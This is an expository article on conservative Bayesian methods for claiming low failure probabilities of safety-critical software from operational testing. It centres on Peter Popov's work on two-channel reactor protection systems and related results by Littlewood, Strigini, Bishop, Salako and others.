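# Peter Popov on conservative Bayesian claims about failure probability from operational evidence

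## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

Peter Popov is a Reader at City St George's, University of London, and a specialist in software dependability, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on computer systems. The university's staff profile, *Peter Popov*, records that he joined its Centre for Software Reliability in 1997. The Centre works on risks from design faults and has long studied how far a record of operation or testing, usually without failures, can justify the claim that a safety-critical system will rarely fail.

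Most of the answers come from Popov's colleagues. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and David Wright worked out what failure-free testing can show. Littlewood and Wright, with Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and Andrey Povyakalo, later developed much of conservative Bayesian inference, a method that needs only a few statements of belief from an assessor and derives the worst conclusion consistent with them. Popov's own work mainly concerns systems with two redundant channels. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) studied how an assessor could state and update beliefs about such a system. In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) examined the assumptions behind a conservative method that others at the Centre for Software Reliability had proposed. According to the Centre's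 publication list, Popov and five others also published a bound in 2014 for a system with one hardware channel and one software channel.

### The reactor example

The protection system of a nuclear reactor is meant to shut the reactor down when the plant enters a dangerous state. In an example from Popov, the pressure in the reactor rises above its normal level, and the software reads one sensor after another until it identifies the anomaly, then brings the plant to a safe state. Popov counts that whole sequence as a single *demand*. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its real conditions of use.

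Some software experts used to reject the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as meaningless, arguing that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, reply that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise, and that the pfd measures this uncertainty.

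The pfd is unknown, so Bayesian inference treats it as a random variable, as if the system were a random draw from a population of better and worse systems and the assessor had to judge which kind it was. The *prior* gives the assessor's probabilities for the possible values of the pfd before any testing, and the *posterior* gives them afterwards. To calculate the posterior, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by the chance that a system with that value would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

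Suppose an assessor thinks a shutdown system is equally likely to have a pfd of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and the system then handles 500 demands without failing. The chance of this is about 0.7% if the pfd is 1 in 100 and about 95% if it is 1 in 10,000. The assessor's probability that the pfd is 1 in 100 therefore falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

### Counting clean demands

A system with pfd *p* handles any one demand with probability 1 − *p*. If the demands are independent, it handles *n* of them in a row with probability

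(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without failing, so a failure-free run of that length is poor evidence that the pfd is any lower. To claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete it only 1% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.01 gives *n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 4,603 demands.

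*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which a utility company volunteered to use statistical testing to show its regulator that a software-based reactor protection system met a target probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. The test required 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. For small targets, the required number of failure-free demands is close to 4.6 divided by the target probability, so a target ten times smaller requires about ten times as many demands.

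| Target pfd | Clean demands for 99% confidence | Time at one demand per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 192 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,000 | about 5 years |
| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | about 525 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | about 525,000 years |

The gap between the top two rows mattered in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement for its software-based protection system was a pfd no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. Statistical testing after licensing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

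### Confidence levels and probabilities

The 99% in this calculation is a classical confidence level. It means that a system that missed the target would probably have failed during the test. A regulator would like to know the probability that this particular system meets the target, which the confidence level does not give.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate how awkward the difference can become with a shutdown system that has two channels, A and B, and works if at least one of them works (a 1-out-of-2 system). Testers run channel A alone on 100 random demands, then the whole system on 50, and neither test produces a failure. For the statement "the pfd is below 1 in 1,000", the formula above gives a classical confidence of 9.5% for channel A and 4.9% for the whole system. Yet the whole system must be at least as reliable as channel A, because it works whenever A works.

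A careful classical statistician could credit the system with 150 demands, because the pair would also have handled the 100 that A handled alone. But someone has to notice this correction, and the next case will need a different one. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor gives zero prior probability to every combination in which the system is worse than A. The posterior probability of those combinations is then also zero, whatever the tests show.

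The Bayesian form also allows prediction. An operator cares less about the pfd as such than about whether the system will survive the demands of the next year or the next decade, and a classical bound on the pfd does not translate into a probability of that. With a posterior the calculation is short. The simplest prior is the uniform one, which treats all values of the pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean demands it leads to a posterior density of (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of surviving *m* further demands is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ over that density:

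∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵐ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Under this prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean demands to reach a 99% probability that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than the classical count. The same record gives only about an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who wants 99% assurance of survival can claim it for only the next 46 demands. If *m* equals *n*, the formula gives (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is barely more than a half, so even a long clean record gives only roughly even odds of another equally long one.

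Littlewood and Wright warn against treating the pfd as 1 in 1,000 once a system has passed the 99% test. The remaining 1% of probability covers everything from 1 in 1,000 up to certain failure, and the claim doesn't specify how that 1% is distributed over the range.

The uniform prior is also open to objection because it is hardly neutral. Before testing begins, it gives a 99.9% probability to a pfd worse than 1 in 1,000, and a competent design team could fairly say that this underrates their work. Littlewood and Wright use it for illustration because real prior beliefs are hard to elicit, and they recommend a prior based on actual knowledge wherever an assessor has any. Worst-case priors are a way to state such knowledge cautiously.

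### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Some reliability targets are far too strict to be supported by this arithmetic. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite requirements of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours for civil airliners and less than one failure in a trillion hours for a processor in urban trains. The airliner requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

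For a system that runs continuously, operation is measured in hours instead of demands. With a comparable ignorance prior on the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini find that after *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). An observer with no prior belief who wants even odds that the system will survive a further billion hours must therefore first see it run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure.

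Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had reached the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the wait is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies. A test with tolerable error rates would need three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

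Removing faults as they appear does not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew about twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and removing one improves reliability little.

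Engineers do not rely on testing alone. They also know who built the system, by what methods, and whether anyone has proved parts of it correct, and this knowledge could justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but ask how strong the prior would have to be. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their worked cases, an assessor who puts that chance at 50% after the test must have put it at 45.8% before, so the test added about four percentage points.

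A development record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced ten successes in ten projects, and the assessor starts from ignorance about its success rate, the probability that the eleventh project succeeds is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target, even assuming that the new project resembles the old ones. Proofs help, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description that may not match the real system and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining all these sources would support somewhat higher claims, but nothing close to one failure in a billion hours.

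Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about what anyone can know in advance, and such systems may still exist. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly had only three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, and people knew this because very many switches had run for a long time. For a new design, Littlewood and Strigini see two options. A certifier can accept the system on other grounds, as happens with airliner software, where the guidelines prescribe good practice and set no numerical target for software errors. Or engineers can design the plant so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Guidance for the British nuclear industry at the time took the second approach, and allowed no claim of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

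Popov, Littlewood and their colleagues cite both arguments as limits on any assessment that records only whether the whole system failed. They ask whether a record of each channel's failures could give more confidence for the same amount of testing. They could not simply multiply the two channels' pfds, because experiments had shown that redundant programs do not fail independently. By 2021 Popov was concerned that when a conservative estimate misses the target, an assessor cannot tell whether the system is too unreliable or the estimate too pessimistic.

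### What the count assumes

Every figure so far depends on four conditions.

The test demands must occur with the same probabilities as in real use. For the reactor in Littlewood and Wright's account, engineers defined scenarios, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then varied details such as the size and position of the break. Suppose one scenario makes up 1 in 500 real demands, the software always fails on it, and the simulator never produces it. The true pfd is then at least 1 in 500, but the simulated tests will not reveal this failure, however many are run.

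The testers must also notice every failure. Bishop and colleagues list a perfect "oracle", the check on whether the system responded correctly, among the assumptions behind the figure of 4,602. If the oracle missed half of all failures at random, the 99% claim would need about 9,200 demands with no detected failure.

Independence between demands is an idealisation. Littlewood and Wright find it reasonable for a reactor, where real demands are far apart in time and the system probably retains nothing from the last one after a restart. A system that runs continuously needs a separate argument that the effects of any moment soon fade, both in the system and in its surroundings.

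Finally, the system must stay the same. If a test reveals a fault, the system has to be repaired, because no regulator will license a protection system with a known fault. The simplest policy is to restart the count from zero after the repair, but a developer who may retake the test indefinitely will eventually pass, since a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test on each attempt. Littlewood and Wright instead count the earlier failure when assessing the repaired system. With the uniform prior, a failure on the 1,000th demand means that the repaired system must complete 5,635 further demands without failing. A failure on the last demand of the first test requires only 2,033 more, which they consider too lenient. They prefer to state the requirement as a probability of surviving a given number of future demands, since a failed test then always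 leads to a longer one.

Even these rules treat the pfd as unchanged by the repair. This is cautious if the repair only removes a fault, but not if it introduces a worse one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this problem but do not resolve it.

An assessor will seldom be sure that all four conditions hold, and Bishop and colleagues point out that this doubt lowers confidence in the final claim. If the assessor is 95% sure of the conditions, and 99% sure of the pfd claim given that they hold, the minimum confidence in the claim is only about 94%. More failure-free demands could not raise that minimum above 95% unless they also reduced the doubt about the conditions.

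## Stating prior belief so that the claim errs on the side of caution

An assessor who cannot run tens of thousands of demands can still use what people knew about the system before the test, but must express that knowledge as a prior. Few experts can reliably supply a complete prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts deal with comparatively few products and rarely learn the true probability of failure on demand of the reliable ones.

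Assessors usually choose a standard prior distribution that keeps the calculation simple, such as the uniform. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete distribution adds assumptions the assessor never held and cannot justify. Plentiful data would outweigh these assumptions, but a safety-critical system produces few failures or none, so the conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of distribution.

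A prior that looks pessimistic can still lead to an overly optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a program has no design faults, and uses a uniform prior for its pfd if it does have faults. On average, a faulty program would then fail on half of its demands. But programs that bad fail almost at once, so a short clean record nearly rules them out. After 1,000 clean demands, this assessor would put the risk of a failure in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 2,000. Had the assessor assumed that a faulty program has a pfd of about 1 in 1,100, the same record would leave a risk of about 1 in 6.

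### The worst prior that fits

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) began with an argument that Bishop and colleagues had met in real safety cases. An expert who was 99% confident that a pfd was below 1 in 100,000 would treat it as certain that the pfd was below 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is sound. Their expert states a single belief, a confidence of 1 − *x* that the pfd is at most *y*. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and they looked for the one that makes failure on the next demand most likely. Before any testing, this worst prior has probability 1 − *x* at *y* itself and probability *x* at a pfd of 1, which is certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

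*x* + *y* − *xy*.

The expert's doubt *x* counts in full towards the pfd. To treat the pfd as 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues concede that this requirement is too severe to be useful.

Failure-free demands quickly lower the worst-case failure probability, because a system that always fails could not have survived even one of them. The worst-case prior must then place the expert's remaining probability at a pfd below 1. For an expert who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000, the worst-case failure probability starts at about 1 in 95 and falls to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 failure-free demands.

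Later papers apply the same procedure to other claims. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes how the assessor chooses the quantity to claim, works out how likely the observed record is for each possible pfd, and states the few beliefs that the evidence supports. From all the priors that fit those beliefs, the assessor then takes one that gives the most pessimistic answer. The updating is ordinary Bayesian inference.

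With only one stated belief, the claim can never improve on *y*, however long the system runs without failure, because the worst prior has no probability below *y*. Bishop and colleagues expected real experts to find this too pessimistic, and suggested adding a *probability of perfection*, the probability that the system has no design fault and so has a pfd of zero. They thought experts would be more comfortable with this than with a claim about a very small pfd. A simple function, a simple design and a formal proof are reasons to think that the developers got everything right. It is harder to argue that a system is too complex to be correct yet almost never fails.

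Some prior confidence that a system is perfect, meaning that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero, can greatly reduce the worst-case failure probability. For an expert who is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 2,000, the worst-case failure probability after 1,000 failure-free demands is about 1 in 1,900. If the expert assigns 50 of those 90 percentage points to perfection, it falls to about 1 in 5,400.

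Strigini and Povyakalo took this further and asked the assessor only for a probability of perfection. A perfect system survives any number of demands, so the chance of surviving any period is at least as high as this probability. For a lifetime of 10,000 demands, a 90% probability of perfection guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failure. Without it, the assessor would have to show a pfd of about 1 in 100,000 to claim the same chance.

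The remaining probability belongs to an imperfect system, for which the assessor needs to assume the pfd that gives the lowest chance of surviving future demands. The clean record all but rules out a high pfd, and a system with a very low pfd is unlikely to fail in the future, so the worst value lies in between. It depends on how many demands the system has survived and how many it still has to face. When the two numbers are equal, a 50% prior probability of perfection gives at least an 83% chance of survival, and a 90% prior probability gives at least 97%. As the number of future demands grows, the worst-case chance of survival falls towards the prior probability of perfection.

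### A worked case

An assessor might be 90% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 100,000 and want to be 99% sure that it is below 1 in 10,000.

The 90% could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in 100,000. The pessimistic choice is the top of that range, where a good system is least likely to produce a clean record and so gains least credit from one. The other 10% does most harm just above 1 in 10,000. Any lower and it would count in favour of the claim, while at a much higher pfd a clean record would soon discredit it. The worst prior therefore has probability 0.9 at 1 in 100,000 and 0.1 just above 1 in 10,000. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and after *n* clean demands they are

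9 × ((1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001))ⁿ.

For 99% confidence, the odds must reach 99 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 11. That takes about 26,600 failure-free demands, compared with about 46,000 for the classical test of the same target. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the assessor believed in the system beforehand.

| Prior belief that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands for 99% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
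|---|---|
| 50% | about 51,100 |
| 80% | about 35,700 |
| 90% | about 26,600 |
| 95% | about 18,300 |
| 98% | about 7,800 |

An assessor whose confidence in the prior belief is below about 61% needs more demands than the classical test does. The strength of the belief matters much more than how small a pfd it concerns. If the assessor were 90% sure that the system was perfect, the number of demands needed would fall only from 26,600 to about 24,000. Zhao and colleagues note that, for beliefs of this form, no amount of testing supports a claim of a pfd lower than the one in the prior belief, here 1 in 100,000.

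The same arithmetic is little help for ultra-high reliability. Suppose the target is 1 in a billion and the assessor is already 90% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 10 billion. Reaching 99% confidence in the target would still take about 2.7 billion clean demands, or some 300,000 years at one demand per hour. A million clean demands would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to about 90.01%, so nearly all of the 99% would have to come from evidence other than testing.

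### Where the beliefs come from

A 2013 paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo and the papers that built on it apply CBI to two-channel systems, using only data on whether the whole system failed. Popov credits these papers with mathematical rigour but has two reservations. They do not explain how a practitioner would arrive at the beliefs the method requires, and their guarantee of conservatism holds only for records without failures.

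The first reservation matters because the answer is very sensitive to the stated belief. In the worked case, raising that belief from 90% to 95% cuts the testing needed by nearly a third, and few experts could say which figure is right. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get even one or two such figures from an expert.

Salako and colleagues reply that a few limited beliefs are easier to support with evidence than a whole distribution. CBI encourages assessors to state only what they can justify. Comparing the worst case with the result from a particular prior shows how much confidence that prior adds on its own. An implausible worst case can also show assessors that they have left out something they know.

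That is a good reason to prefer CBI to an arbitrary curve, but the assessor must still decide whether to write 90% or 50%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after long operation, then reducing it to allow for doubts about the data. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also use the operating experience of earlier systems to support a claim of perfection in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Strigini and Povyakalo identify two difficulties with such arguments: a long run without trouble does not prove that an earlier product was perfect, and the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. They propose replacing perfection with a pfd very close to zero, which deals with the first difficulty, but admit that the necessary evidence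 about development methods is not widely available.

### Records that contain failures

Popov's second reservation applies to the papers he aimed it at. By then, Zhao and colleagues, with autonomous vehicles in mind, had proved a version of the single-system result that allows failures. It requires one further belief, that the pfd cannot be below a certain limit.

This lower limit has no effect when the system has not failed, but it matters a great deal after a failure. If the assessor in the worked case sees one failure and the pfd cannot be below 1 in 100 million, the theorem implies that the test must run to about 116,000 demands in total, with no second failure. If the limit is 1 in a million billion, the total is about 277,000. Without a lower limit, the good system in the worst prior may be perfect. The failure rules out that possibility, and no number of later successes can restore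 the claim.

Strigini and Povyakalo had encountered the same fragility in their own method and defended it. They argued that when a product reputed to have no design faults fails, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the fault, and the argument for perfection no longer holds.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a general solution for a different claim, the probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands without failing. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and states a probability that the pfd lies in each. Salako and Muhammad prove that in the worst prior each interval's probability is concentrated at a single point, and they give equations for finding these points, whether or not the record contains failures.

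Salako and Muhammad compared their result with the uniform prior, under which 4,602 failure-free demands give 99% assurance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They kept only the uniform prior's probabilities that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in a million and below 1 in 10,000, then used the worst prior consistent with those two values. That prior requires 46,861 failure-free demands for the same assurance. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's shape between and beyond those two points. If the record includes one failure, the totals are 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one.

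Once a failure has occurred, the assessor must state probabilities for at least three intervals. With only two, the worst-case chance of surviving the next *m* demands is zero, however many successes accompany the failure. Salako and Muhammad do not consider this too cautious, because such limited beliefs cannot rule out a system that nearly always fails. To avoid a worst case of zero, the assessor needs evidence that the pfd is probably very small but not zero. Bishop and colleagues thought experts would find this kind of belief uncomfortable. The newer theorems therefore extend the guarantee to cases with failures, but they require more of the beliefs whose source Popov questioned. Salako and Muhammad list how best to obtain these beliefs as an open problem, and suggest that assessors might give a range for each probability instead of a single figure.

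They also repeat a warning from several earlier papers that the worst prior for one claim need not be the worst for another. Suppose the assessor in the worked case has seen 1,000 clean demands and asks about the next 1,000. With the prior derived for the 1 in 10,000 claim, the risk of a failure is about 1.8%. The worst prior for this question puts the doubtful 10% at a pfd of about 1 in 1,400, which raises the risk to about 3.6%. An assessor who reused the first prior would understate the worst-case risk by half while believing the answer to be conservative.

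### When the tests may not be independent

All these calculations treat the outcomes of different demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknowns: the pfd, *x*, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes come in clusters. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

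(1 − *x*)(1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ is 1, this reduces to 1 − *x* for any *n*. A system that passes the first test then passes all the others, so a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. In practice, this could happen if the test demands are easier than those in real operation, or if the check on the system's responses misses failures.

Salako and Zhao find that if the assessor gives any probability to clustering, conservative confidence first rises with the number of failure-free demands, then peaks and falls towards zero. The opposite kind of dependence, in which failures and successes tend to alternate, makes almost no difference when no failures have been observed.

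Their first paper still required a complete prior for the pfd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) removed that requirement, so the model can be applied to the worked case. If the assessor gives clustering a 5% probability, confidence in the claim starts at 90%, peaks at about 93% after about 22,000 clean demands, and then declines. Even if that probability is only 0.5%, the peak is just below 99%. Confidence declines because a system with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 and independent tests should eventually fail, so as the clean record grows, clustered tests of a worse system become a better explanation for it.

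Confidence no longer declines if the 90% belief is that the system is perfect, because a perfect system never fails. It keeps rising, but only towards about 94.7%, since a clean record could also come from perfectly clustered tests. A few scattered failures can rule out perfect clustering, because they show that outcomes change from one test to the next. In some of Salako and Zhao's examples, a long record with isolated failures eventually supports more confidence than a clean record of the same length. An assessor with a clean record has to examine the test itself for evidence against clustering, by checking how the demands were generated and whether the oracle would have caught a failure.

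## Using the record of each channel in a redundant system

All the calculations so far use only the number of demands on which the system failed. A protection system with two channels can also provide a record of each channel's failures. If channel A misses a demand and channel B shuts the reactor down, the system has succeeded, but the log can still show that A failed. This detail could strengthen a reliability claim or show that it is unjustified.

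### Why the channels do not fail independently

The simplest way to use the channel records, estimating each channel's pfd and multiplying the two, works only if the channels fail independently. If they did, two channels each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would make a system with a pfd of 1 in a million, and a few thousand demands on each channel would be enough to show it. Littlewood and colleagues explain that using separate development teams does not guarantee independence, because some demands are harder to program for than others and different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

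Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each channel has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each channel then has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their pfds. In general, the system's pfd is the product of the two channel pfds plus the covariance of the channels' failure probabilities across demands. The covariance can be negative, if each channel is more reliable on the demands where the other is more likely to fail, but Littlewood and colleagues know of no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation for a particular system.

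Where one channel contains no software, engineers often know how its pfd varies between kinds of demand. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014), which Popov co-wrote, uses this knowledge to bound the system's pfd. It assumes that the software's failures fall first on the kinds of demand where the hardware-only channel is weakest, then on the next weakest, until the software's whole pfd is accounted for.

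### Four outcomes instead of two

A *black-box model* records only whether the whole system failed. A *white-box model*, which the 2002 paper calls "clear box", also records which channel failed. Here *a* and *b* are the pfds of channels A and B, and *s* is the pfd of the system, the chance that both channels fail on the same demand.

| Channel A | Channel B | Probability | Black-box record |
|---|---|---|---|
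| works | works | 1 − *a* − *b* + *s* | success |
| works | fails | *b* − *s* | success |
| fails | works | *a* − *s* | success |
| fails | fails | *s* | failure |

The probability of a whole record is proportional to the product of these terms, one for each demand. Black-box inference requires a prior for *s* alone, while white-box inference requires a joint prior for *a*, *b* and *s*. The assessor must therefore also say how learning about one of them would change beliefs about the others.

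This becomes much harder as the number of components grows. In *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, Popov (2013) counts 15 unknown probabilities for a system of four components. Popov proposes splitting the system into small overlapping views and using the detailed views to correct the coarser ones. In numerical trials, this often but not always made predictions more accurate.

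### When a clean record lowers confidence

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini looked for simpler priors for the two-channel case. The standard choice for counts of this kind is the Dirichlet distribution, which treats the assessor's prior beliefs as counts of imaginary demands in each of the four outcomes. Updating adds the real counts to the imaginary ones. The expected system pfd is then the number of joint failures divided by the number of demands, with real and imaginary cases counted together. The way the remaining demands divide among the other three outcomes does not affect it. Littlewood and colleagues report that the whole posterior for the system pfd is the same whether the model uses the channel records or only the system's failures. An assessor who chooses a Dirichlet prior for convenience therefore learns nothing more about the system pfd by recording each channel separately.

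Another simplification suits channels that have long been used elsewhere. The assessor treats their pfds as known exactly and is uncertain only about how often they fail together. In the worked example, *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 0.0005. The system cannot be worse than its better channel, so *s* lies between 0 and 0.0005, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior over that range. Before testing, the median is 0.00025, meaning *s* is equally likely to be above or below that value. Littlewood and colleagues then calculate the median for several records of 10,000 demands.

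| Failures in 10,000 demands | Median *s*, black-box | Median *s*, white-box |
|---|---|---|
| A fails 10 times and B 5 times, never together | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |
| A fails 10 times and B 5 times, always together when B fails | 0.000375 | 0.00044 |
| None | 0.00007 | 0.00042 |

The white-box results make sense when the channels fail. Under the prior, about half of B's failures should coincide with failures of A. Five failures of B with no coincidences suggest less overlap between the channels than the prior implies, and five coincidences out of five suggest more. The black-box model leaves this evidence out, so its estimates are slightly too pessimistic for the non-overlapping channels and too optimistic for the overlapping ones.

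Strangely, the clean record makes the system look worse. After 10,000 demands on which neither channel fails, the white-box median rises from 0.00025 to 0.00042. This happens because *a* and *b* are fixed. At least one channel fails with probability *a* + *b* − *s*, so demands with a failure can be rarer only if *s* is larger. We would expect a failure on about 15 of the 10,000 demands if the channels never failed together, but on only about 10 if A failed whenever B did. A clean record is extremely unlikely in both cases, but about 150 times more likely in the second.

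Littlewood and colleagues accept that nobody would see 10,000 clean demands from channels this unreliable, but note that the effect occurs for any number of demands. After 100 demands, when a clean record is the most likely result, the median still rises slightly, to about 0.000253. A long clean record would naturally suggest that the channels are better than the assessor thought, but this prior rules that out in advance.

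They also tried the same device as a conservative shortcut. An assessor who can give only upper limits for *a* and *b* treats those limits as the exact values and keeps the original prior for *s*. In their numerical trials, this always gave a more pessimistic answer than the full prior, provided the record was reasonably likely under that prior. In one trial, A failed 20 times and B 15 times in 4,000 demands, never together. With the full prior, the assessor could be 90% sure that the system pfd was below 0.00049, compared with 0.0029 using the shortcut.

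After 4,000 failure-free demands, however, the shortcut raised the median from 0.00225 to 0.00635. The full prior also raised it, to about 0.0035, because it too gave little probability to the channels being much better than expected. The shortcut is therefore least useful for a failure-free record, which is what a safety assessor most hopes to see. Littlewood and colleagues had not found general conditions that guarantee the shortcut is conservative, and they expected the difficulties of white-box inference to make it unattractive in many cases.

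### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) avoid the problem of overlapping failures by making a different kind of claim about one channel. Channel A has a pfd, as before, but channel B has a probability of perfection, that is, of having no faults. Their model comes from Sizewell B, where the software in the primary protection system ran to about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim that it had no faults. The hard-wired backup was so simple that such a claim was at least conceivable.

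The two fit together well because perfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the assessor knows both probabilities, whether A fails on a particular demand says nothing about whether B is perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a deliberately harsh assumption, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, and obtain

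system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound is the product of the two probabilities, which would not be valid if both were pfds.

In practice the assessor knows neither number exactly, and doubts about them may be linked, for example if both design teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding to the product a separate probability for faults common to both channels. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which raises the bound in the example to about 1 in 9,000. They argue that the difficulty of particular demands should not link the doubts, because evidence for perfection, such as a machine-checked proof, covers all demands equally.

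They also discuss what happens when a channel fails in testing. If B fails, the failure disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers must replace the channel. If A fails, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which may also lower their confidence in B.

### What one channel failure does to the claim

Popov took the assumptions behind this bound, turned them into a white-box prior and asked how it responds to different records. If B is perfect, the system never fails, so *s* is 0. If B is imperfect, the system fails exactly when A does, so *s* equals *a*. Let *q* be the probability that B is imperfect and *f* the assessor's prior density for A's pfd, and suppose that belief in B's perfection does not depend on A's pfd. The prior for the system then has

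- probability 1 − *q* at *s* = 0;
- density *q f*(*s*) for *s* above 0.

This lets the assessor derive the whole system prior from beliefs about the channels, without the separate beliefs about the system that later conservative Bayesian papers require. But it commits the assessor to an odd view of channel B. If A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, B may be perfect or may have a pfd of 1 in 500, but it cannot have a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Popov doubts that anyone could easily justify this view.

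With such a prior, a single failure of B removes all belief that B is perfect, as it should. In the white-box model, each demand on which B alone fails multiplies the probability of the record by *b* − *s*, which is 0 if B is perfect because *b* and *s* are then both 0. A joint failure also rules out perfection. After either kind of failure, the model treats the system as no more reliable than A alone. Popov considers this too pessimistic to be of practical interest, since the second channel no longer adds to the system's assessed reliability.

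A failure of A alone multiplies the probability of the record by *a* − *s*. If B is imperfect, *s* equals *a* and the probability of the record is 0, so only a perfect B could have produced it. Everyone expected A to fail occasionally, yet one failure of A alone makes the assessor certain that B is perfect and that the system will never fail, even if the assessor had thought B very unlikely to be perfect.

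Such a record can reasonably raise confidence in B, which has just handled a demand that A missed. The effect is absurdly strong because the model assumes that an imperfect B never does this. Suppose instead that an imperfect B fails only on demands where A also fails, and on 90% of those. One failure of A alone would then raise a 50% belief in B's perfection to about 91%. The harsh assumption is safe in the original bound because it only replaces an unknown probability with 1. When it is used in a prior, it becomes a firm claim about how B behaves, and evidence against that claim counts as proof that B is perfect.

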